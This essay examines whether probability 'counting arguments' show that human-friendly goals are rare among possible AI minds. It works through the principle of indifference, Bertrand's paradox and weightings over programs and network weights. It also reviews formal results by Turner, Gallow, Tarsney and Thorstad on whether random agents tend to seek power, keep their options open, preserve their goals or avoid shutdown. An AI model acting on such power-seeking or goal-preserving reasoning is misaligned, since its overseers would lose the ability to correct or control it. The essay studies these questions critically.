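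*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If they would, even a global dictator might have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. A wide range of human minds could then produce such a future. The same would be true of AIs only if people's agreement about what is good came from reasoning that any intelligent mind would find compelling, rather than from a psychology that humans happen to share.

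Forethought also gives an illustrative example in which humanity faces a 20% risk of not surviving, and a future it does survive to see is only 10% as good as it could be. Removing the risk would gain 2% of the best achievable value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72%. This fits MIRI's statement that a goal system that is 90% right doesn't deliver 90% of the value. But a tenth of the best achievable future could be far better than the world today, and it is certainly better than a galaxy with nothing of value in it. If a near miss typically keeps that much, many near misses belong in the target region, even though exact matches are just as rare.

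## The objection that there is no neutral way to count minds

Claims about how rare human-like values are all treat some possibilities as equally likely, such as the two answers to a design question or the scores that a utility function might give an outcome. The usual justification is the principle of indifference. The economist John Maynard Keynes's version, which Shackel quotes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, is that alternatives are equally probable, relative to what a person knows, if the person knows of no reason to choose one over another. If the principle fails for minds, the numbers in the rarity argument need some other basis, however complex or fragile human values are.

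### Why people accept the principle

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer (2009) thinks the principle of indifference is close to true by definition. If the probability of a claim measures how much reason someone has to believe it, then two claims must be equally probable for a person who has no reason to prefer either. He admits that this assumes reasons come in amounts.

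The principle has also led to correct predictions. Suppose someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines that are two needle-lengths apart. If every angle is equally likely, and so is every distance from the nearest line, the chance that the needle crosses a line is 1/π, or about 32%. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen reports in the chapter *Indifference* of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that people have tried this several times and that the results agree very well with the prediction. The physicist Jaynes writes in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that James Clerk Maxwell correctly predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which cases were equally possible.

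Van Fraassen divides the principle into two parts. One gives equal probability to equal portions of a range, and the other treats facts as independent when there is no known connection between them. The toy example with twenty fair coins used both. So did Daniel Bernoulli in a prize essay of the 1730s on the orbits of the planets. All six known planets orbited within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. He gave each planet a 1 in 12 chance of orbiting that close and multiplied the six chances together, which gives about 1 in 3 million. Because Bernoulli already knew that the orbits were aligned, he took this small probability as evidence that something other than chance had aligned them. The argument about AI values instead uses a similarly small probability to predict that the values won't match ours, which makes sense only if chance, or something like it, sets those values.

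### Bertrand's chord

In the late nineteenth century the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a series of problems in which the principle gives contradictory answers. In the best known, an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Someone then draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

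Suppose the person picks the two ends of the chord at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite that corner, which has a probability of 1/3.

The person could instead pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Chords closer to the centre are longer, and each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre. So the chord is longer than a side if the point is on the inner half of the radius, and the probability of that is 1/2.

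Or the person could pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is that point. The chord is long enough if the point falls inside a circle with the same center and half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something as uniform, and nothing in the question favours one method over the others. Shackel points out that a chord isn't a point in the plane, so the set of chords has no length or area of its own. To measure it, we have to match each chord with a number or a point and use the length or area of the resulting set. There are infinitely many ways to do the matching, and he thinks it likely that any answer between 0 and 1 can be reached by one of them. The same problem arises for minds. Drawing humanity as a dot on a map gives mind space an area, but only because someone chose where to put each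 mind.

Some matchings may be worse than others. Shackel rejects the midpoint method because all diameters share one midpoint, so the method gives the set of all diameters a probability of zero. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, avoids this problem by excluding diameters, which leaves all three answers unchanged.

### The cube factory

In a simpler example from van Fraassen, a factory makes iron cubes with sides of at most 1 centimetre. What is the probability that a cube's side is at most half a centimetre?

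| Quantity treated as uniform | Largest value | Value when the side is 1/2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of side | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of face | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes. Each length corresponds to exactly one volume, but equal steps in length aren't equal steps in volume, so a probability distribution can't be uniform over both.

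More generally, if the side raised to the power *k* is uniform, the probability is 2^−*k*, which is about one in a million for *k* = 20 and about 93% for *k* = 1/10. A defender of the principle can fairly refuse to consider such artificial quantities. Huemer gives a similar case, in which someone asks for the probability that the playing card in a stranger's pocket is the four of clubs. The obvious answer is 1/52. A person could get 1/6 by first dividing the possibilities into threes, fours and everything else, and then dividing the fours into clubs and non-clubs, but hardly anyone would find that convincing. The cube factory is harder to dismiss because length, area and volume are all ordinary quantities.

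Many people reply that these questions are incomplete, and that each has only one answer once someone explains how the chord was drawn or how the factory sets its machines. But Shackel quotes van Fraassen's response that the principle was meant to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem. If we have to learn which quantity is uniform before we can use the principle, we no longer need it. Likewise, if we know how an AI gets its goals, we can work out probabilities from that process, but without that knowledge we can't get them from the principle alone.

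### Infinitely many minds

If minds are programs, as Yampolskiy assumes, there are infinitely many of them and they can all go on one numbered list. No probability distribution treats every item on such a list equally. Suppose each has probability *p*:

- If *p* is above zero, any group of more than 1/*p* programs has a total probability above one.
- If *p* is zero, all the programs together have a total probability of zero.

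Neither total can be right, because the probabilities of all the programs must add up to one. Cosmologists face a similar difficulty when they ask how improbable the constants of nature are.

The second step relies on *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Shackel notes that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought nobody had properly justified this rule. Without it, each program could have probability zero while the whole list had probability one. Shackel worries that the resulting theory of probability might be too weak to be acceptable. Dropping the rule also wouldn't settle how common human-like values are. If every program has probability zero, the remaining rules allow an infinite group of programs to have any probability from zero to one, provided infinitely many programs are outside the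 group.

Another idea is to go down the list and see what share of the minds so far have human-like values, then ask what this share approaches as the list gets longer. The result depends on the order. In the usual order of the whole numbers, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half are even. But we could list two odd numbers for each even one:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ...

If the whole numbers are listed with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches one third. Other orders could make it approach any value from 0 to 1. The same is true of the share of human-like minds if there are infinitely many of them and infinitely many others. For example, listing one human-like mind after every strange one would make the share approach a half. Listing programs by their binary code looks less contrived, but the code for a given mind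 depends on the programming language, so the order does too.

Utility functions raise a different problem. A utility function over three outcomes is a set of three scores, or a point in three-dimensional space, so we can measure a group of such functions by its volume. With infinitely many outcomes, the space has infinitely many dimensions, and nothing in it behaves like ordinary volume. For example, a ball of radius 1 can hold a smaller ball of radius 1/4 centered halfway out along each axis, with no overlap between the small balls. In three dimensions there are three small balls, but here there are infinitely many. Equal balls should have equal volume. If that volume is above zero, the large ball has infinite volume. If it is zero, then anything that a numbered list of such balls can cover also has zero volume, and in the standard cases that includes the whole space.

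We can still define probability distributions over these functions. MIRI's example of a randomly generated utility function uses one, drawing each outcome's score separately from the same range. But many other distributions are possible, and nobody can justify this one as the result of making no assumptions.

### What counts as one possibility

Even when the number of possibilities is finite, we have to decide what to count. For example, a machine might either help or not help when someone is watching, and either help or not help when nobody is, so it has four possible behaviours. Three switches control it. The machine helps when watched if switch A is on, and helps when unwatched if switch B or C, or both, is on. We might describe it as having one of three goals: to help people, to look helpful, or to do something unrelated. A programmer could also replace the switches with a two-line program,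 in which each line is "help", "help if watched", "help if unwatched" or blank.

How likely is the machine to help in both situations?

| What we treat as equally likely | Number of cases | Cases that help in both situations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Goals | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Switch settings | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Two-line programs | 16 | 9 | 56% |

The switches here stand for the *weights* of a neural network, which are the adjustable numbers inside it and have nothing to do with a weighting of possibilities. The table's four answers are fairly close together, but different weightings can give enormously different answers. In the earlier toy example, a mind had to give the human answer to twenty yes-or-no questions. If every combination of answers is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 1,048,576. If instead every *number* of human answers from 0 to 20 is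 equally likely, it is 1 in 21. Evidence also affects the two weightings differently. Once we learn that the first fifteen answers are human, the chance that the other five are too is 1 in 32 under the first weighting and 16 in 21, or about 76%, under the second.

Each way of counting can also be carried out in several ways. Suppose a network weight lies between 0.001 and 1. If its value is uniformly distributed, there is about a 10% chance that it is below 0.1. If its logarithm is uniformly distributed, which makes each tenfold range equally likely, the chance is two in three. Counting goals raises the same problem. "Make paperclips" could count as one goal or as an endless series, one for each number of paperclips, and the same is true of "give people good lives".

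The sceptical 2026 LessWrong post, which set out the argument as a default assumption, uses Bertrand's chord to attack it. According to the post, many arguments about AI goals tacitly rely on a uniform prior over something unknown, and "random" has no meaning until we know something about how the sampling works. Classifying future AIs by their goals also maps very complicated systems onto a much simpler space, which the post compares to the Mercator map, where Greenland looks almost as big as Africa.

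The comparison is good, but it also helps the other side, because Greenland has a true area that anyone can check on a globe. One commenter argued similarly that there is a fact about which space and process real AIs come from, even if we are uncertain what it is. The post's author agreed but thought we should study that process directly, because the proportions we see after sorting minds by their goals may be badly distorted.

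The commenter also asked whether, in the meantime, we should give even odds to a superintelligence spending its time on some bizarre project. The author said no, because deep ignorance doesn't justify 50% any more than it justifies near certainty. The commenter then proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, assuming the payments could be made either way. Anyone who would take the bet seems to have at least a rough probability in mind. The author accepted this, but was reluctant to bet at anything close to even odds.

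People who reject the count still have to make decisions about AI, and they may have other reasons to worry. They also can't use a count to reassure themselves, because showing that most minds are harmless would require the same neutral way of counting as showing that most are dangerous.

### Using symmetry to pick an answer

Jaynes thought Bertrand's problem has a single correct answer. He agreed that it is risky to be indifferent between events, because our intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable. He proposed being indifferent between *problems* instead. Bertrand doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so if the question has an answer, it can't depend on either.

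Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. If the chords must have the same distribution in circles of every size, the probability is 2^−*q* for some positive number *q*. This excludes the method of picking two random ends, because chords whose ends are evenly spread on one circle don't have evenly spread ends on a smaller circle inside it. The two remaining methods have *q* = 1 and *q* = 2. A straw that crosses one circle may also cross another slightly to one side, and only *q* = 1 gives the same distribution for both, so the probability is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle until they had 128 successful tosses, and the chord lengths closely matched his prediction.

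Drory shows that the same three symmetries, under rotation, changes of size and changes of position, can produce any of Bertrand's answers, because the mathematical form of a symmetry depends on how we imagine someone choosing the chord. In his view, the argument was a description of tossing straws all along, so the straws didn't confirm an abstract argument. Shackel similarly objects that Bertrand asked about chords of a circle and didn't require a chord of one circle to line up with a chord of another.

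Jaynes acknowledged that his method had limits. He said that a precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any distribution on a given circle, and that his prediction holds when the thrower's aim is poor compared with the size of the circle. He also couldn't see how to calculate the probability that a mixture of wine and water is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. He suspected that this problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could respect all the symmetries.

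One candidate symmetry for AI goals is swapping the names of outcomes. If nothing in the problem distinguishes a galaxy full of flourishing civilisations from a galaxy that is a particular jumble of rock, each must have the same chance of being the AI's favourite, and MIRI's conclusion about random utility functions follows. But Jaynes also thought that the statement of a problem should include anything that common sense suggests could affect the result. For a real AI, this includes what its developers wanted and what it learned from, and both distinguish the two galaxies.

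### Counting at the level that explains the rest

Huemer's solution is to apply the principle to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. Sue's 100-mile drive takes between one and two hours, and we want the probability that it takes at most an hour and a half. If every duration is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. If every speed from 50 to 100 miles per hour is equally likely, it is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains the duration.

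In another of his examples, scientists create a conscious brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neither. The physical state explains the feeling, so we should count physical states. The probability of pain is therefore 2.5%, not the one third we would get by treating pain, pleasure and neutrality as equally likely.

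Huemer's rule suggests that we shouldn't count an AI's goals if something more basic explains them. As Belrose and Pope note in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the rule would allow us to count goals only if goals explain behaviour and not the reverse. Counting network weights looks better, but training explains the weights, so the rule seems to direct us to the training process instead.

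Huemer uses the rule mainly to defend learning from experience. Suppose one process produces a series of results, with the same unknown chance of success each time. He argues that this chance explains the results, so we should spread our probability evenly over its possible values rather than over the possible series. Applied to the twenty questions, that gives the weighting with 1 in 21. This weighting may not be right for minds, since twenty features of a design may have twenty different causes. But his argument shows that a defender of indifference needn't accept one in a million.

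Huemer calls his solution partial. We may not know which level is most basic, and people may disagree about whether a proposed level exists. He suggests using the most basic level we know of and revising our probabilities if we discover a more basic one. If neither of two descriptions is more basic, he allows that there may be no definite probability.

That last case may be common. Sue's speed in miles per hour and her pace in minutes per mile are two ways of stating the same fact, so neither explains the other. Yet if we treat every pace from 0.6 to 1.2 minutes per mile as equally likely, the answer goes back to 1/2. We can follow Huemer's rule, start from how fast she drove, and still not know which scale to use.

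### Asking whether the evidence is symmetric

The philosopher Roger White defends the principle by arguing that the paradoxes rest on a mistake about evidence. His argument works for the cubes. If we divide the possible face areas into four equal ranges, a side of at most 1/2 puts the area in the lowest range, and a longer side puts it in one of the other three. If our evidence supported a short side exactly as well as a long one, and also supported each of the four area ranges equally, it would have to support "the second range" exactly as well as "the second, third or fourth range". This is absurd, because the longer claim is true whenever the shorter one is and could be true in other cases too.

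The argument never uses the principle of indifference or any numerical probabilities, so White concludes that the principle isn't to blame and that we were wrong to think the evidence was symmetric in both ways at once.

This protects the principle by weakening it. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* calls the principle that White and Keynes defend weak. It requires equal confidence in claims that the evidence supports equally, but it doesn't imply that claims are equally supported whenever there is no evidence about them. Anyone applying it to AI goals must therefore first show that the evidence supports an AI having one goal as much as it supports an AI having another. Knowing very little about either goal isn't enough.

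Even this weaker defence is controversial, and *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that it fails. One objection to the defence is that we can't always compare the support for two claims. Having no reason to prefer one claim to another may not mean having equal reason to believe both, just as someone who can't rank a poem against a bridge needn't think they are equally good. This objection also undermines Huemer's argument that the principle is nearly true by definition.

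### Setting a limit on size

Yudkowsky considered only minds whose specifications fit in a trillion bits. He was asking what all minds or some minds do, so he didn't need to treat them as equally likely. But a limit like this makes the number of minds finite, so a uniform distribution over them exists.

With a limit, however, the count is almost entirely a count of the largest permitted minds. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so about half of all strings of up to a trillion bits are exactly a trillion bits long, and 99.9% have one of the ten greatest lengths. The share of minds with a given property might also never converge as the limit rises. For example, about two thirds of the strings of up to a trillion bits have an even number of bits, but if we raise the limit by one bit, the share drops to about one third. Human-like values presumably don't depend on whether a program's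 length is even, but nobody has shown that the share of minds with such values converges, or that it would converge to the same number in another programming language.

A commenter on the 2026 post suggested a more realistic limit, which is to count every possible setting of one enormous neural network's weights in a fixed computer number format. There are finitely many settings, and a real computer could store each one. The post's author thought this was a more reasonable starting point. But the usual formats pack numbers much more densely near zero, so about half of the positive values they can store are below 1. Treating every stored pattern as equally likely is therefore quite different from treating equal intervals of values as equally likely. The author also pointed out that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs,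 but legs are not hard to select for.

### Being indifferent between weightings

Someone who can't choose a weighting might give all of them equal probability and take the average. Shackel calls this *meta-indifference* and argues that it runs into the same problem. The set of possible weightings has no natural measure either, so there are many ways to treat its members equally, and they give different averages. Choosing between those ways would require applying the principle of indifference again, and so on without end. A defender of the rarity claim wouldn't need an average if nearly every reasonable weighting gave human-friendly goals a small share, which is how the commenter on the 2026 post replied to Bertrand's paradox.

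## Conclusions that hold under many different weightings

The commenter who gave this reply accepted that there are many ways to spread probability over possible minds, but argued that the choice hardly matters. Almost none of these weightings gives much weight to minds that value human happiness unless someone builds information about human values into the weighting. The post's author answered that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness as the original. A short piece of mathematics supports the commenter's claim and also shows why the author's answer is good.

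### Averaging over every relabelling

Suppose there are *N* possible minds, and humans could accept the goals of *r* of them. Any weighting of the minds, however lopsided, can be shuffled so that the same weights go to different minds. Over all possible shuffles, each mind gets each weight equally often, so its average weight is 1/*N*. The total weight of the acceptable minds therefore averages *r*/*N*, which is their share of all possible minds.

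For example, suppose three minds have weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and only one of them is acceptable. That mind gets each of the three weights in a third of the shuffles, so its average weight is one third.

A rare region can't get a large weight in many of the shuffles, because that would make its average weight too high. In the earlier toy example, one mind in 1,048,576 had human-like values, so the average weight of those minds across all the shuffles is also 1 in 1,048,576. If a fraction *f* of the shuffles gave them at least half the total weight, their average would be at least *f*/2, so *f* can be at most 2 in 1,048,576, which gives a precise meaning to the commenter's "almost none".

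"Almost none of the shuffles" is a statement about probability only if every shuffle is equally likely. Averaging over the shuffles then gives the same result as weighting equally whatever we started by counting. For the machine with three switches, the average chance of helping in both situations is 25% if we shuffle weights among behaviours and 56% if we shuffle them among two-line programs, the same figures we got by counting each.

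This result is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They considered methods that look for a high-scoring item in a finite collection by checking one item after another, without repeats. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the items, all such methods do only as well as checking items at random. Here the training process is the search method and the acceptable region is what it has to find. Averaged over every place the region could be, no process finds it more often than chance.

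The same is true of looking up a word in a dictionary. With 100,000 words, a reader can open the book in the middle, see which half the word must be in, and repeat, which takes about 17 steps. Averaged over every order in which a printer could arrange the words, this method takes about 50,000 steps, the same as checking words at random, because almost all of those orders are shuffled. The method works in practice because printers put the words in alphabetical order.

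A training process could be connected to human values in a similar way, so that if humans wanted different things, the process would tend to produce different minds. The shuffles move the weights without regard to what humans want, so we can't use the average over them to learn whether such a connection exists or how strong it is.

The commenter makes an exception for weightings that contain information about human values, but thinks this information would have to be very specific and added deliberately. In the toy example, it amounts to twenty yes-or-no answers, which take up less space than three typed letters. Even a million bits is only about 20,000 words of plain text, and an AI that learns from human writing is trained on far more than that. Whether this information affects the AI's goals or only its knowledge depends on how training works.

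The commenter seems to agree that this is where most of the uncertainty lies. Using what they described as the first numbers that came to mind, they put the chance that a random superintelligent neural network is friendly at 1 in 10^9999. They raised it to about 20% for a network that had first learned from human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training, so the final estimate depends almost entirely on beliefs about training.

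### Counting the permutations of a goal

The most developed formal argument of this kind is about how AIs with different goals would behave. MIRI's claim that most final goals give an AI a reason to acquire resources also needs a weighting. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something similar without choosing a weighting.

Turner and colleagues study agents in a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world in which the agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. A *reward function* gives the reward for every state and represents the agent's goal. An optimal agent collects as much reward as it can over time. Roughly, they define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck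 in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can settle in the better of two gets 2/3.

These averages depend on the distribution of rewards. If only the switched-off state has any reward, being switched off gives the agent the most power. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function only with its own permutations, the functions produced by swapping its rewards between states.

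Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example with three outcomes, based on the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his goal assigns the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
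|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six goals make it best to stay alive. Any other set of three different scores would give the same four out of six, so the result doesn't depend on how likely an agent is to have one set rather than another.

Turner and colleagues prove similar results for more complicated environments, and for distributions over goals as well as single goals. Suppose Pac-Man has a 90% chance of preferring the ghost, a 6% chance of preferring the cherry and a 4% chance of preferring the apple, so he will probably die. Only two of the six ways of rearranging these percentages put the 90% on the ghost. Under the other four he will probably survive, so survival still wins what they call a vote among the permutations.

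Optimal agents don't always seek power in the paper's sense, so the result isn't a tautology. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the move that leads to more power is a detour and is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

They also acknowledge that counting votes treats the permutations equally, though some may be much more likely to occur than others. AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is information about where in the table an AI will be. But Turner and colleagues add that it may still be hard to find a permutation that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

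Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorem beyond optimal agents. A decision-maker only needs to be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that swapping its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the Pac-Man example, for every setting that leads to the ghost, at least two others lead to fruit. This is true even of a crude decision-maker that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only if the number is 1, but not of one that picks the ghost whatever its settings are.

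So the theorem needs a premise about the process as well as one about the number of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game with far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it. Most goals about the final screen would therefore lead an optimal agent to leave the room. But DQN, an early learning algorithm, wasn't good enough at exploring to leave, whatever rewards it got for collecting items. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable. If so, it should also be easier for designers to give these algorithms a chosen goal, as long as the designers can tell which settings produce it.

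### Objections to counting permutations

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the number of permutations is very weak evidence of what an agent will do. One of his examples replaces the single state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour going in.

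Suppose, for example, that Pac-Man has ten slightly different game-over screens, and we count each one as a separate outcome alongside the cherry and the apple. If no two outcomes have the same score, dying is best in ten twelfths of the permutations, up from one third with a single game-over screen.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two options. They can accept the result, in which case people could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad finds the second option more plausible, but it implies that the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

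He makes a similar point about his own values. When an old lady needs help crossing the street, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If those four numbers were shuffled among the outcomes, a crime would have the highest value in three quarters of the permutations. Yet he doesn't think he was lucky to end up with the values he has, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

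The comparison is less reassuring for AI than Thorstad suggests. His values came from human genes and a human upbringing, so we know a good deal about why the other permutations were unlikely. He argues that even imperfect moral learning and training data would be enough for a superintelligence to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI could reach that conclusion and not care. His example does show that we need some account of how an agent gets its values before counting the alternatives is useful.

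Turner now takes a similar view of his own theorems. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted that reward changes a network's weights during training, but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. If so, the fraction of reward functions that favour survival isn't the fraction of trained networks that will try to survive. Turner has since called both papers irrelevant counting arguments, and says he misdirected thousands of hours to this work. He still thinks the results are informative about agents that choose actions by comparing outcomes.

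### Drawing goals from a distribution

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow chooses a probability distribution over goals instead of counting permutations. He then asks what an agent, whom he calls Sia, would do with a goal drawn at random from that distribution. He grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are like a random sample, but he thinks it is fair to object that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do it.

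Under Gallow's distribution, Sia likes every possible world equally on average, and she is as likely to like a world more than average by some amount as to like it less by the same amount. How much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. Gallow proves from these assumptions that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first is to seize resources and the second is to leave them alone.

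This doesn't contradict Turner's results, which depend on what an agent can choose later. Going right is usually better for Pac-Man because he can then pick whichever fruit he prefers. A one-off choice leaves nothing to choose later, so neither act has that advantage.

For most of his other results, Gallow also assumes that Sia may care about what she does, not only about how things end. Suppose she wants to calculate digits of pi. Taking over more computers might help her later, but she might also hate to interrupt the calculation. Gallow doesn't think we can rule this out if we claim to know nothing about her desires.

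He does find some weaker tendencies. When Sia has more than two options, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, provided her desires follow the same bell curve for every world. In one of his examples, she chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Under his more general conditions, she always has at least a 25% chance of choosing each of three acts.

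Sia also tends to keep her options open when she has a series of choices to make. Suppose someone offers her ten prizes, one a day, and she can take only one. If the prizes' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so she has a 90% chance of waiting.

The last tendency is to preserve her desires. Suppose Sia can keep her current desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two outcomes is better by her current standards. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, *a* with new desires. When the values she currently assigns to these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute a stronger version of this idea in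 *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

None of this amounts to a drive to survive or gain power. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. Roulette has a one in six chance of killing her, but if she survives, she can choose again. Her tendency to keep her options open makes her likely to pull the trigger. He also points out that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but rarely choose either.

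Gallow's numbers depend on his distribution too. One reader objected that Sia would probably value similar worlds similarly, so the values she assigns them shouldn't be independent. If the last nine prizes were so alike that she valued them equally, her chance of waiting would drop from 90% to 50%. In an online discussion, Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could think of and asked critics which one they would use instead.

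Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper with results that hold for a family of distributions and don't assume independence. He mainly requires that a distribution be *symmetric*, so that swapping the values of two outcomes always gives an equally likely goal. The distribution must also leave every range of goals possible and give probability zero to agents that are indifferent to everything.

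Tarsney measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries expand the range in every direction, as having more money or computing power might, the agent chooses the first situation with probability 1 and would accept a small risk to get it.

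These conditions are demanding because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also considers cases, as in Turner's work, where one situation offers a relabelled copy of everything available in another, but he can prove only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the situation containing the copy. He shows that no notion of power that predicts behaviour in this way can rank all the options an agent might face. He expects better predictions when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

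Tarsney and Gallow get different results partly because they define outcomes differently. Tarsney allows an agent to reach the same outcome by different routes. For Gallow, choosing a different route is enough to make the outcome a different world, so one act can never offer every lottery that another act offers plus some additional ones.

Symmetry is also a stronger assumption than it looks. It excludes the case of the nine similar prizes, because swapping one of them with the first prize would give a goal that isn't equally likely. If ties have probability zero, every symmetric distribution over *N* outcomes gives each outcome the same 1/*N* chance of being the agent's favourite. These distributions all give the same answer about how rare human-like goals are, but this adds little support, because only distributions that treat the outcomes alike were included.

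### Giving a range instead of a number

Someone who distrusts all these weightings might refuse to give a probability at all. Uncertainty that people can't put numbers on is often called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk. The LessWrong post expresses some sympathy for this refusal, and the commenter meant the bet of one cent against a billion dollars as an objection to it.

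At those stakes, someone who cares only about expected winnings should accept the bet if the chance of survival is above about one in a hundred billion. So accepting shows only that they don't think survival is almost impossible, not that they have a particular probability in mind.

One way to make this attitude precise is to use a set of priors instead of a single one. Suppose Alice finds several weightings reasonable, and they put the chance that an AI will have acceptable goals at 10% to 60%. If a ticket pays $100 when the goals are acceptable, she buys it for less than $10, sells it for more than $60, and does neither at prices in between. This fits the post, which reports a reluctance to bet near even odds that faded as the odds got more extreme.

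A better objection based on betting uses two tickets. Bob offers Alice the ticket above for $45, and another for $45 that pays $100 if the goals are *not* acceptable. Alice would pay at most $10 for the first and $40 for the second, so if she considers them separately, she refuses both. But together they cost $90 and are certain to pay $100, so she has turned down a sure profit of $10. She can avoid this mistake by considering the two offers together, although she may not know that a second offer is coming.

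A company deciding whether to release an AI also can't refuse every bet, because it must either release the AI or hold it back. One common rule is to choose the option with the best worst case across the set of priors. Suppose that releasing the AI is good if its goals are acceptable and disastrous otherwise, while holding it back has a known, modest downside. Under this rule, Alice will act as though the chance of acceptable goals were 10%, even though her range goes up to 60%.

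New evidence can also widen the range. Suppose Alice's set contains both priors from the toy example with twenty design choices. One treats the answers as separate fair coins, and the other gives even odds that a single cause set every answer to the human one. At first, the chance that all twenty answers are human ranges from about one in a million to 50%. After she sees fifteen human answers, it ranges from about 3% to more than 99.99%. To narrow the range, Alice needs evidence about whether the answers have a common cause, and more human answers would provide it slowly. Even after eighteen, the fair-coin prior gives only a 25% chance that the last two are human as well.

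## Weighting goals by how short their descriptions are

Anyone who wants a single probability instead of a range has to choose a weighting, and equal weights don't work on an infinite list of minds. The best-developed alternative gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. This weighting, often called the *universal prior*, is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence.

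### Making the weights add up

A computer can read a program made of 0s and 1s and print an output, which could be the full specification of a goal. If someone chose the program's bits by tossing a fair coin, the chance of getting a particular program of length *L* would be 2^−*L*. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed using these chances as weights. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, compares the idea to a monkey in front of a computer. A goal's weight is the chance that the monkey types a program that prints it.

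The simplest version of this fails because the weights add up to infinity. There are 2^*L* strings of *L* bits, each with a weight of 2^−*L*, so if every string counts as a program, the programs of each length have a total weight of one, and there are infinitely many lengths.

The solution, which dates from the 1970s, is to require that each program's own bits mark where it ends. The computer reads one bit at a time. If 10 is a complete program, the computer stops reading there, so 101 can't be another program. A set of programs is *prefix-free* if no program in it is the beginning of another. One example is the set 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one.

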